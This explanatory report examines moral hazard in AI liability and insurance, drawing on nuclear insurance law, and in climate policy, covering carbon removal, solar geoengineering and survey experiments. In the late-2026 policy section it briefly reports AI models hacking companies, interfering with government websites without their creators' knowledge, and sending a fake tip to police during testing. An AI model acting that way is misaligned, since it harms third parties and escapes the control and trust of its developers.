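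Economists call the effect of an expected rescue "charity hazard". The standard example is the 2008 financial crisis, when banks were too big for governments to let them fail. Trout argues that no government can credibly promise to abandon an industry that the economy or national security depends on, and that American administrations of both parties increasingly see AI that way. A government may also help without saving the company, by containing the damage, paying victims or offering cheap loans and contracts. Such help seems to have been limited after the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, but the companies responsible still relied on the government's emergency services. A disaster could also turn the public against AI and lead to harsh regulation, and developers who expect such punishment have less reason to count on a rescue.

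A liability cap does harm only if it is lower than what the company could pay. A cap of 20 billion would make no difference to a developer with 10 billion. The same cap could remove most of the incentive that liability gives Alphabet.

### What nuclear power did with the same problem

When American companies began planning nuclear power stations in the 1950s, they could not buy enough insurance to cover a serious accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It required operators to carry the 60 million dollars of private insurance then available, promised up to 500 million more from the government, and capped total liability at the combined 560 million.

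In 1975 Congress changed the second layer so that every operator has to help pay if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the private policy covers. The private policy now covers 500 million dollars per site. Operators would contribute up to about 158 million per reactor, which brings the total to about 16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to pay more.

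The case for the Act is that it created an insurance market where none existed. Victims can claim from a much larger fund than a single operator might have, and Trout notes that insurers are ready to send staff and money as part of the government's emergency plan. The Act also directs claims towards the operator, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. Trout also says Congress phased out the government's own guarantee because it feared charity hazard.

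The incentives look much worse. Trout points out that contributions to the second layer don't depend on how risky a plant is, so the operator at fault contributes the same amount per reactor as its most careful competitor. If an accident would cost $100 billion, an operator with one reactor that cut the yearly chance of an accident by a percentage point would save $1.58 million a year in expected contributions, while the public would save $1 billion.

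It is much harder to say whether operators took less care. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, when both layers were in place. Trout concedes that sceptics of insurance have a point here, but nobody knows how many such accidents there would have been without the insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts its premiums to what it finds. Since the Act has covered American commercial reactors from the beginning, there are no uncovered ones to compare them to.

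Japan offers a rough comparison. Its law does not cap a nuclear operator's liability, but the reactors at Fukushima still melted down in 2011. The operator could not pay for the damage, and the government kept it in business.

American operators became much more careful after Three Mile Island, although their liability was still capped. They realised that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and share good practice. They also formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a customer-owned insurer that sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. In one case, INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by passing damning information to the federal regulator.

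Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. The case suggests that capping liability need not undermine safety if other pressures are strong enough. But a nuclear operator still has a lot to lose under a cap, because an accident can destroy a plant worth billions and the regulator can revoke its licence. The mutual also mainly covers damage to the operators' own plants, which they have the strongest interest in keeping safe. By contrast, an AI developer might still have its model, its computers and most of its customers after the model attacks a power grid.

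### Making developers answer for more of the harm

Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a victim has to show that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Reformers often favour strict liability for dangerous activities, but it does not solve the judgment-proof problem, and in some cases negligence works better.

In the example, a developer under strict liability can lose its assets even if it takes the precaution, so the precaution only halves its expected payment, from 2% of its assets to 1%. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing if disaster strikes, so the precaution saves it the full 2%. The precaution is then worth buying for a developer with more than 25 billion dollars, compared with 50 billion under strict liability.

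This advantage disappears if the court does not know which precautions were worth taking. Trout notes that courts judge negligence mostly by comparing a company to the rest of its industry. If every developer skips precautions to keep up with the others, a company can meet that standard and still be dangerously careless. Strict liability gives each developer a reason to look for precautions that nobody else has tried, and leaves lawyers less room to argue that a developer is not liable. It therefore suits rich developers and new technologies better than it suits small companies facing enormous losses.

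Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed holding developers liable for risking harms too large for anyone to pay for or insure. If a smaller accident showed that a developer had also risked a much larger one, courts would award punitive damages on top of compensation.

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance each year of causing an accident that costs 1 billion dollars, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs 1,000 billion. Each risk has an expected cost of 0.1 billion a year. Ordinary damages make the developer pay for the first but hardly at all for the second. If a court adds 1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer expects to pay 0.2 billion a year, the full expected cost of both risks. It would then pay for the risk of disaster in advance, while it still exists and has the money. In principle, a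 court could put a price on human extinction and charge developers for creating a small chance of it.

But the court has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The developer may also find it easier to prevent the smaller accidents than the disaster. If it halved the chance of the accident and left the disaster just as likely, its expected payment would fall to 0.1 billion, although the expected harm would still be 0.15 billion. The court would have to double the punitive damages to correct this. If the disaster came without any smaller accident first, the developer would never pay. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges or legislators would have to change the law.

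### When insurers make companies safer

Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy for a judgment-proof company. If the developer in the example had to insure the full 100 billion dollars, a fair premium would be 2 billion a year without the precaution and 1 billion with it. The precaution would then save 1 billion in premiums and cost 0.5 billion, so the developer would take it.

Insurance encourages the precaution only if the insurer notices it and charges less. If the premium were the same either way, the precaution would save the developer nothing, and insurance would remove even the small incentive that came from risking its own 10 billion. The same problem arose with the warehouse owner who dismissed the watchman, but here most of the loss falls on strangers.

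Insurers cannot cover 100 billion either. Suppose they cover 20 billion, and the policy pays only after the developer has lost its own 10 billion, an arrangement that Trout says Weil would prefer. The precaution then saves 1% of 30 billion, or 0.3 billion a year, still less than it costs. To change this developer's behaviour, the insurer would have to make the precaution a condition of cover, as some cyber insurers do when they require customers to use more than a password to log in.

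Trout finds that companies can take either more or less care with insurance than without it. Car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer. But some insurers reduce payouts without reducing harm. Some that cover hacking help customers hire lawyers who bury damning information, and some that cover employers mostly teach them how to avoid being sued.

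The evidence on pollution is the most relevant to AI. Insurance seems to have reduced rare, severe accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes to have increased small, frequent releases. Trout's explanation is that insurers have to study the danger before they sell a large policy that could ruin them, whereas with thousands of small policies they can wait for claims and adjust their prices. Insurers do badly when harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos, because by then the careless company may have closed and the employees who priced the policy may have left.

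Competition can weaken insurers' efforts to improve safety, since an insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals. A monopoly insurer avoids this problem but may have its own reason to hold safety back. Under a negligence rule, better precautions at one company raise the standard that courts expect of the others, and because the monopoly insures them all, it could face more claims. According to Trout, the weakest arrangement is a national fund with a fixed levy, such as the American fund for oil spills, which charges by the barrel. Such a fund pays victims but gives no company a reason to be careful, so it makes sense only alongside strict regulation.

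AI developers have little insurance against disasters. Their existing policies almost certainly exclude acts of war, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most of the risk insurers carry from AI agents is in older policies that neither mention it nor charge for it, and that more insurers are adding exclusions. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single fault could lead to thousands of claims at once.

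Trout proposes requiring a few leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance for named catastrophes. They would not be allowed to use a captive, an insurer they own, because it would do little to question them. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI agents, expects premiums to be high but affordable. Insurers suggested yearly premiums of 6% to 10% of the amount covered for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, and Trout doubts that they would willingly offer much more than $500 million of coverage.

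Even if premiums tracked care perfectly, $2 billion of cover would barely change the calculation in the example. The precaution would cut a fair premium by only 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million a year. Nearly all the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections, research and conditions. That may be enough, as American Nuclear Insurers also covers only a small part of what a severe accident could cost. But the insurer would then be acting much like a private regulator, and Trout admits that insurers would struggle to judge the risk at a particular AI company. Most of the people who could judge it work for the developers.

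### A mutual, or money from investors

Partly for that reason, Trout would like the developers to form a mutual insurer, as the nuclear operators did, which would borrow engineers from its members. If they refused, the government could threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

A mutual can also put more money at risk. Suppose six developers, each with 10 billion dollars, agree to pay for one another's disasters with everything they have. If one of them takes the precaution, the group saves 1% of 60 billion, or 0.6 billion a year, which is more than the 0.5 billion it costs. The developer itself still saves only 0.1 billion, so the others have to compel it to take the precaution or help pay for it. They now have good reason to, because its disaster would bankrupt them too.

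Real developers are unlikely to agree to so much. A mutual with a lower limit would give its members less reason to police each other, and one with only a few members could not survive many claims. The members of an AI mutual would also be rivals, whereas American nuclear operators in 1979 were mostly regulated local monopolies with little to gain from one another's delays. An AI developer might use a safety rule to hold back a competitor, or all the members might settle for weak rules that let them keep racing. Trout responds that an accident at one company would damage the whole industry, so even selfish developers should want the others to be careful. The nuclear operators concluded this only after an accident.

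Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors, who deposit it in a fund and collect interest. If a specified disaster happens before the bond expires, some or all of the deposit goes towards covering the damage instead of back to the investors. Trout and colleagues list such bonds among the possible ways to cover the largest AI risks, along with a developers' mutual and government backing. Alphabet has already used them to insure against earthquakes.

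Alphabet cannot influence whether an earthquake happens, but an AI disaster depends partly on the developer, so a bond could create the same moral hazard as an ordinary insurance policy. In theory, investors would demand more interest from careless developers, and $90 billion of bonds would close the gap in the example. But bond investors do not usually inspect laboratories, and they know less about AI than the company selling the risk. Bonds are better at paying victims than at preventing disasters, and like all insurance, they offer no protection against extinction.

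### American policy in late 2026

The Trump administration is relying on lawsuits to keep AI safe. On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that Congress should not give AI companies "a blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He said the best way to guarantee safety is to make the creators liable for what they build.

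The request that prompted Bessent's remark was narrower than the exemption he said the companies were asking for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies, which an Associated Press report that month described as an antitrust waiver. It would protect competitors that discuss slowing down together, but would not stop the victims of an AI system from suing. FedScoop also mentions that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, a request that fits Bessent's description better.

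*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent repeated the point on CNBC. Bessent imagined companies warning of a 10% chance of extinction and asking for exemption from liability for it, and said that the government would refuse. Refusing is sensible, because an exemption would move the developer in the example from the second row of the table to the last. But refusing does not move the developer to the first row, and extinction is the one harm that liability can do nothing about. Bessent also cannot bind a future government that has to decide whether to rescue a bankrupt AI company.

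American law may not even hold developers liable for much smaller harms. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others have hacked companies and interfered with government websites without their creators' knowledge. Courts have barely tested how existing law applies. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own, and it is unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent should pay. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable".

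Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is close to a negligence rule. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would hold developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would apply ordinary product liability to AI (Barnes & Thornburg, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 combines negligence and strict liability, and would void contract terms that unreasonably limit a company's liability (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026).

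These proposals would settle who owes the money, but a bankrupt company still couldn't pay it. To make sure the money is available, Congress would also have to require insurance or large reserves. Insurers would then need far better information about accidents. On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Trout and colleagues want the government to require public disclosure of severe incidents, and want insurers to pool what they know in a shared database. The same records would help courts decide, under Weil's proposal, how close a small accident had come to being a large one.

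## How can the promise of a future technical fix delay action now?

The promise of a technical fix can weaken precautions before the fix exists. For example, a government that expects cheap carbon removal in 2060 may cut emissions less this year. Some economists see nothing wrong with that, because a rational decision-maker can always ignore an extra option and so should never end up worse off for having it.

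Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions costs 80 today, removing it later would cost 50, and leaving it in the air would cause 200 of harm. A government certain that removal will work saves 30 on every tonne it leaves for later. If removal has a 90% chance of working, the expected cost of waiting is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 200 = 65, which is less than 80. At 50% the expected cost is 125, so a rational government keeps cutting emissions. It should wait only if the chance that removal works is above 80%.

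*The Intergenerational Transfer of Solar Radiation Management Capabilities and Atmospheric Carbon Stocks* (Goeschl, Heyen and Moreno-Cruz, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion about solar geoengineering. In its model, a generation that develops the technology for its successors cuts emissions less, even if both generations are rational and want the same things. The paper regards this as sensible use of a partial substitute for emission cuts, not as moral hazard. *Are there reasons against open-ended research into solar radiation management?* (Quaas, Quaas and colleagues, 2017) adds that research may reveal that the technology is harmful. It finds that research makes deployment more likely and can reduce expected emission cuts, but that neither effect is normally a reason to avoid the research.

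The objection holds for a single decision-maker who judges the odds correctly, bears the consequences and sticks to a plan. Real climate policy often does not meet these conditions.

### What turns a substitute into a harm

The simplest problem is that a government may overrate a fix and so put off too much mitigation. Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield (2018), in *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies*, point out that a government can also err by defining its goal too narrowly. Burning less coal slows warming and cleans the air, while carbon removal only slows warming. If avoiding a tonne in the example also prevented 40 worth of harm to people's lungs, the net cost of avoiding it would fall from 80 to 40, and removal at 50 would be the more expensive choice even if it were certain to work.

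Countries with different interests can do badly even if each acts rationally. Fabre and Wagner model climate negotiations in which some countries fear that geoengineering could be catastrophic. That fear can support an agreement to cut emissions more, even if nobody uses geoengineering. Research can then undo the agreement, whatever the result. If geoengineering proves safe, countries use it instead of making the cuts. If research confirms the danger, the threat of its use disappears and countries return to small cuts. Either outcome can leave the world as a whole worse off.

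A generation that develops a fix also has to consider how its successors will use it. In Goeschl and colleagues' model, the next generation may care less about the side effects of solar geoengineering than the present one does. The following example uses their formulas with invented numbers. Without cuts, emissions would add 10 units of carbon. Cutting *A* units costs *A*², and using solar geoengineering to mask the warming from one unit causes side harm of 10. Carbon that is neither cut nor masked causes damage equal to the square of its amount, multiplied by 4 if the climate proves sensitive and by 0.5 if it does not. The two outcomes are equally likely.

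Without the technology, the present generation does best to cut 6.9 units, at a total expected cost of 69. If it develops the technology for successors who share its values, it cuts only 4 units and the total falls to 52, before the cost of research. Successors who count only a fifth of the side harm would overuse the technology, even in the milder climate. The present generation then cuts 5 units to leave them less carbon to mask, and the total is 65. Distrust of the next generation therefore leads to more cuts in this example. If the successors ignored the side harm completely, the total would be 75, and the present generation would do better not to develop the technology.

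Generations can also disagree about how much the future matters. In the model by Quaas and colleagues, the first generation decides whether to do research, the second decides how much to cut emissions, and the third decides whether to use solar geoengineering. The first may want the second to sacrifice more for the third than the second is willing to. Research showing that geoengineering is safe would make the second generation cut emissions even less, while research showing that it is unsafe would make them cut more. If bad news would make them cut only a little more, the first generation may be better off without the research, even if it is free.

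### A good fix and a government that cannot keep its word

Misjudgement and distrust are not the only ways for a fix to backfire. Acemoglu and Rafey (2023), in *Mirage on the horizon*, describe a fix that works as promised, has no side effects and belongs to a government that wants the best for everyone. It can still do harm, because the government cannot commit itself to future carbon taxes. Events in their basic model happen in this order:

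1. Energy firms decide whether to pay for clean technology.
2. Newcomers replace some of the firms and inherit any clean technology free of charge.
3. The government sets a carbon tax.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and pay the tax on their emissions.

The government sets the tax after firms have made their investments, so it has no reason to charge more than the damage done by one more unit of carbon.

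In a simplified version with invented numbers, there are 100 firms, each emitting one unit of carbon if it is dirty and none if it is clean. If the air contains *S* units, the total damage is *S*²/2, so one more unit does about *S* of damage and the tax per unit is *S*. Switching to clean technology costs 24, and each firm has a 60% chance of losing its place to a newcomer before it benefits. A tax of 60 is just enough to make switching worthwhile, because a 40% chance of saving 60 is worth 24.

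As a result, 40 firms switch and 60 do not. If 50 switched, the tax would be only 50, and a firm that paid 24 to avoid it could expect to save only 20. If 30 switched, the tax would be 70 and more firms would want to switch.

Society would be better off if 76 firms switched, since each of those switches would prevent at least 24 of damage. The government could encourage them to switch by promising a tax of 60 in advance. But once 76 firms had switched, another unit of carbon would do only 24 of damage, so the government would lower the tax. The firms foresee this and do not invest. Acemoglu and Rafey cite governments that changed course, such as Australia, which repealed its carbon tax in 2014, and Spain, which went back on solar subsidies after production costs fell unexpectedly.

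Now suppose everyone learns that carbon removal will take 10 units out of the air. If 40 firms still switched, 50 units would remain and the tax would fall to 50. Firms expect this, so investment drops until the tax would no longer fall. Only 30 firms switch, emissions rise to 70, and after removal the air contains 60 units, as before, so the tax stays at 60.

Solar geoengineering works differently in the model because it reduces the damage from every unit of carbon. If it reduces that damage by 25%, the tax reaches 60 only when the air contains 80 units of carbon.

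| Expected fix | Firms that switch | Climate damage | Cost of switching | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1,800 | 960 | 2,760 |
| Removal of 10 units | 30 | 1,800 | 720 | 2,520 |
| Solar, masks 25% | 20 | 2,400 | 480 | 2,880 |
| Solar, masks 40% | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Solar, masks 60% | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

Removal lowers the total by 240 here, but it would have lowered it by 550 if 40 firms had still switched. The solar fix that masks 25% of the damage makes things worse, and the one that masks 40% makes them worse still. Beyond 40%, there is no clean investment left to discourage, so improving the fix further only reduces the damage. A fix that masks more than about 45% of the damage leaves society better off than no fix.

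The harm arises because firms were already investing too little, since newcomers inherit clean technology without paying for it. If newcomers replaced only 20% of the firms and switching cost 48, the 25% fix would lower the total by 360. In the full model, removal can also lower welfare if clean firms are so much more profitable that their successors lose a lot when fewer firms switch.

Acemoglu and Rafey also fitted a version of the model to data on world energy use and climate damage. In that version, carbon removal raised welfare, but a solar geoengineering technology that neutralised 10% of climate damage cut investment in clean technology by 79%, increased emissions by 15% and lowered world welfare by 0.11%, or about $84 billion a year. If clean investment had stayed the same, the solar geoengineering technology would have raised welfare by 0.07%.

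A 79% fall in investment is a very large response to such a modest fix. The fall is this large partly because the model assumes that all firms face the same cost of going clean, so a small change in the expected tax can affect many of them. Acemoglu and Rafey show that when costs vary, the tax also falls and welfare can still fall, but the response is weaker if costs vary widely. They call the numerical exercise "primarily illustrative", and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

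The outcome is worst if firms confidently expect a fix that then fails. In the example, when firms expect the 25% solar fix, 20 of them switch. If the fix never arrives, the total cost is 3,680, a third more than if nobody had expected it.

A government that could bind itself to a schedule of carbon taxes would avoid the problem. A government could also subsidise clean investment directly, though some of the problem remains if the subsidies waste money. Nobody can test the prediction about geoengineering yet, because the breakthroughs have not happened. As a historical parallel, Acemoglu and Rafey cite the American market in sulphur dioxide permits, created in 1990. Low-sulphur coal unexpectedly became cheaper to transport, which seems to have weakened the incentive to adopt cleaner technology.

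### Who gains from the promise

Markusson and colleagues doubt that governments are as well-meaning as the one in Acemoglu and Rafey's model. They argue that economists usually treat mitigation deterrence as a decision-maker's mistake, which scientists could correct by explaining that removal should add to emission cuts, not replace them. They think such advice will achieve little, because the promise of removal is useful to powerful people whether or not it is realistic.

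Owners of oil fields and power stations stand to lose money if the world stops burning fossil fuels, and the prospect of carbon removal makes it easier to argue that they can keep operating. It also lets politicians announce ambitious climate targets without the disruption of meeting them soon. Companies can sell carbon offsets, and some began doing so before there were reliable ways to measure what they had removed. Markusson and colleagues suggest that carbon removal may serve these interests best while it remains a promise, because building it would be expensive.

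Carbon markets may add to the problem by treating a tonne removed as equal to a tonne not emitted. Suppose a market limits companies to 100 tonnes of emissions in total, and the government then lets them emit an extra tonne for each tonne of removal they buy. If they buy 10 tonnes of removal, they can emit 110. Net emissions are still 100 tonnes if the removal works, and higher if the stored carbon leaks out, as it would in a forest fire. To prevent this, the government would have to lower the limit to 90, so that companies that buy 10 tonnes of removal still emit no more than 100.

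David Keith similarly complained that the writer Naomi Klein was trying to solve the problems of capitalism instead of those of the climate. Markusson and colleagues reply that powerful interests already influence what counts as a climate problem, so analysts cannot ignore those interests. That is reasonable, but their paper identifies plausible mechanisms without measuring any of them. As with clean coal, the same interests might have resisted emission cuts just as successfully without the promise of a technical fix.

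### How much carbon is at stake

In 2020, McLaren tried to quantify the danger for carbon removal by estimating the "carbon at risk" up to 2100, compared with a path that limits warming to 1.5°C. The estimate is in billions of tonnes of carbon, each equivalent to about 3.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. McLaren distinguishes three ways a promise can lead to extra emissions.

The first is substitution followed by failure, in which planned carbon removal replaces emission cuts and then doesn't happen. Climate scenarios that meet the 1.5°C goal rely on removing 71 to 281 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100. McLaren compares scenarios with more and less removal and estimates that about 70% of the removal replaces emission cuts. In one model of the European Union, for example, adding power stations that burn plants and bury the carbon dioxide reduced the planned emission cuts in buildings from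 87% to 36%. If the removal never happens, that 70%, or 50 to 197 billion tonnes, stays in the air. One study also included machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air and assumed more removal, which raises the upper figure to 229 billion tonnes.

The second route is rebound, in which removal projects cause new emissions. Companies can inject captured carbon dioxide into old oil fields to force out more oil, and burning that oil can release more carbon than the injection stores. McLaren estimates these extra emissions at 25 to 79 billion tonnes. Growing crops for energy can also lead farmers to clear forest elsewhere, which adds as much as 55 billion tonnes.

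The third is imagined offsetting, where people skip emission cuts because they vaguely expect somebody to remove the carbon later. Several people may count on the same removal, like the tree planters in McLaren's example. To estimate how much is at risk, McLaren starts with the 543 billion tonnes of emissions that would cost more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide to avoid, because advocates often promise removal for less than that. McLaren then subtracts what the world may still emit and what the scenarios already assign to removal, and counts all of the remaining 182 to 297 billion tonnes as at risk.

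| Billions of tonnes of carbon | Little removal promised | Central case | Much removal promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | 50 | 156 | 229 |
| Rebound | 25 | 71 | 134 |
| Imagined offsetting | 297 | 216 | 182 |
| Total (rounded) | 371 | 444 | 545 |

As plans rely more on removal, imagined offsetting shrinks because fewer expensive cuts are left to skip, while the other two grow. The totals are far larger than the 80 to 176 billion tonnes that McLaren calculated the world could still emit from 2020 under the 1.5°C goal. They would add 0.6 to 0.9°C of warming under a middling estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon, and 0.9 to 1.4°C under a high estimate.

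These figures are the "plausible worst case" mentioned earlier, not a forecast, and McLaren acknowledges that all three routes may be unlikely to reach their maximum together. The first figure assumes that removal fails completely, but rebound requires removal to operate for a while. The full total therefore best fits a scenario in which people build removal projects and later find that they have not kept carbon out of the air.

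The third route has the weakest support, although it accounts for 80% of the lowest total. There is no evidence that people would skip every cut that costs more than $100. If they skipped only a quarter of them, the totals would range from about 150 to 410 billion tonnes. Even the low end of that range would use up most or all of the remaining budget, so the danger deserves attention even if McLaren's figures are much too high.

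### The case for removal as well as cuts

Some philosophers think the greater danger is too little carbon dioxide removal. *Assessing Carbon Dioxide Removal Technologies Through Transitional Justice* (Fulvi and Mintz-Woo, 2025) starts from the conclusion of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, that removal is now "unavoidable". Emissions have stayed high for so long that even fast cuts would leave too much carbon dioxide in the air, and some sources, such as farming and aviation, will be very hard to eliminate.

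Fulvi and Mintz-Woo accept that carbon removal could be unjust, for instance if energy crops displaced people in poor countries. But they argue that unchecked warming would hurt poor countries and later generations much more, so some injustice may be acceptable on the way to a safer climate. In their view, people who oppose removal as a moral hazard create a moral hazard themselves, because they obstruct something the world needs. They add that studies of public attitudes have found little sign that removal weakens support for other climate policies.

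This is a strong argument against rejecting removal altogether, but a much weaker one against limiting how far governments rely on removal. If a country cannot avoid 10% of its emissions, removing that 10% replaces no cuts, but if it plans to remove 40%, the other 30 percentage points replace cuts it could have made. Fulvi and Mintz-Woo also suggest that if removal failed, the outcome might be no less just than before. That would be true only if nobody had skipped emission cuts because they were counting on removal.

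McLaren agrees that the world will probably need carbon removal and does not want to stop research on it. The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than the argument about moral hazard suggests, and a policy that encouraged removal without letting it replace emissions cuts could satisfy both.

### Separate targets

Most national climate targets are "net", meaning they count emissions minus removals. In 2019, McLaren and several colleagues proposed that governments instead set separate targets for cutting emissions and removing carbon, so that success or failure at one would not change the target for the other.

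The World Resources Institute (WRI) gives the example of a country that emits 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and promises to reduce its net emissions by 95%, to 25 million. Under a single net target, it could cut its emissions to 200 million and plan to remove 175 million. Under WRI's separate targets for emissions and removals, it would have to cut its emissions to 50 million and remove 25 million. If only half the planned removal worked, net emissions would be about 112 million in the first case and 37 million in the second.

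Several governments have adopted versions of this. Sweden plans to reach net zero by 2045 by cutting its emissions 85% from their 1990 level and making up the difference with carbon removal and with emission cuts in other countries. A 2022 California law sets the same date and percentage. Washington state aims for a 95% cut by 2050. These targets mainly set minimum levels for emission cuts, and removal is expected to fill the remaining gap.

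Rules for companies have moved the same way. Since 2021, the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate climate pledges, has required companies that follow its net-zero standard to cut emissions by 90% to 95% before they neutralise the rest. GHG Protocol's *Land Sector and Removals Standard and Guidance* (2026) requires companies that set targets to have an emissions target that does not count removals, while a removals target is optional.

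The EU has not set separate 2040 targets for emission cuts and carbon removals. According to the European Commission's *2040 climate target*, a law adopted in March 2026 requires a 90% reduction from 1990 levels by 2040, of which international credits can supply up to 5 percentage points. The law firm VdA's *Amendment to the European Climate Law* (2026) explains that this is a net target, so removals are deducted from emissions. In 2024 the Commission had said that the EU would need up to 400 million tonnes of removal a year by 2040, but Carbon Gap, a group that promotes carbon removal, complained that the Commission did not define separate contributions for cuts and removals. Carbon Market Watch (2026), a campaign group, was still calling for separate targets after the law passed.

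The EU also plans to let permanent carbon removals count in its emissions trading system, according to ICAP, an international forum on carbon markets. The stated purpose is to offset emissions that are hard to eliminate. Whether removals replace emissions cuts will depend on who can use them and whether the EU lowers its emissions cap to match.

Separate targets also have a weakness, because governments decide which emissions are too hard to cut. WRI found that only 26 of the 72 countries with long-term climate strategies had estimated how large these emissions would be. Most industrialised countries among them expected a share of about 5% to 15% in 2050, but Canada's scenarios ranged from 17% to 44% and Australia's from 36% to 52%. A country that calls half its emissions unavoidable can set separate targets and still rely heavily on carbon removal.

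A target is also a promise about the future, and the government in Acemoglu and Rafey's model fails because it cannot keep such promises. If removal became cheap in 2035, a government could relax its target for emission cuts, and firms that expected this would invest less today. A separate target therefore helps most if it is hard to change and has interim deadlines, which WRI also recommends.

WRI argues that separate targets would reduce mitigation deterrence, but it gives no measurements of the effect. The national and state targets it lists are not due until 2045 or later. Lower emissions in the places that adopted them would not prove that the separation worked, because those places may have wanted deep cuts anyway. A better test would compare similar countries with separate and net targets to see which weaken their planned cuts when removal starts to look cheaper.

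## Does learning about climate technologies reduce support for cutting emissions?

It will take years to find out whether separate targets work, but researchers can test much sooner whether learning about a technical fix changes people's support for cutting emissions. In most experiments on solar geoengineering, learning about it made little or no difference. Support rose in some others and fell in a few.

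### What people say they support

In April 2024, researchers surveyed 2,509 Americans online. Everyone read a short explanation of global warming. Some then read a text about cutting emissions, some read one about solar geoengineering and its risks, some read both, and the rest read neither. People learned from the text about solar geoengineering. About 70% of those who read it knew that some experts see promise in releasing sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, compared to about 20% of the others.

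Yet support for eight climate policies, including a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards, barely changed. People who read both texts scored 0.05 standard deviations higher than people who read neither, which is small enough to be chance. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.)

Earlier surveys mostly found no drop in support for cutting emissions. Malcolm Fairbrother (2016) found that telling people in Britain about solar geoengineering did not change their willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy. Austin and Converse (2021) gave Americans a news article about solar geoengineering and found no significant change in their commitment to mitigation.

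Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues (2019) found that support for cutting emissions dropped among Americans who read about a climate technology. The size of the drop depended on the wording, and the effect was clearest when the text was so optimistic that it suggested "we wouldn't have to do much more" about climate change. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) reported that learning about carbon removal may lower support for emission cuts by making climate change seem less threatening. Hart and colleagues (2022) found no such effect when they compared people who read about carbon removal with people who had also been thinking about climate change.

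Most of these researchers described the technology cautiously, as scientists usually do. A company that wanted to sell it, or to keep selling oil, would probably describe it more optimistically, as Raimi's text did.

### What people do with money and clicks

People can support a carbon tax in a survey without paying anything. Christine Merk and two colleagues (2016) instead gave about 650 Germans the chance to spend their own money on carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Those who had read a text about putting particles into the stratosphere were willing to pay more on average. This result is less secure than it looks, because the main analysis adjusted for answers that people gave after reading the text. If the text also changed those answers, the adjustment could have created a false difference or hidden a real one.

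Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, also adjusted for answers given after the text, but they got the same results without adjustment. They hid the study's purpose as well. In 2022 they asked 2,284 American adults to read three texts on current topics. Everyone read about abortion and gene editing. Depending on the participant's group, the other text was about solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could keep the money or give it to a charity.

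| Outcome | Read about racism | Read about cutting emissions | Read about solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to a climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Plan to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

The solar geoengineering group did not differ significantly from the people who read about racism on any of these outcomes. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo rule out changes as large as 5 percentage points in the share of people who donated and 0.21 points in support for a carbon tax. But only about 15% of people gave to the climate charity, so the study could still have missed a fall of almost a third in the number of donors.

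In the bottom row, people who read about solar geoengineering were 0.20 points less inclined to cut their own emissions than people who read about ordinary measures. The main analysis does not test this gap, because it compares each climate group to the people who read about racism. Judging from the published averages, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred tries, but with several outcomes to compare, it could still be a fluke. If it is real, the most likely explanation is that the text about ordinary measures encouraged people and the one about solar geoengineering did not.

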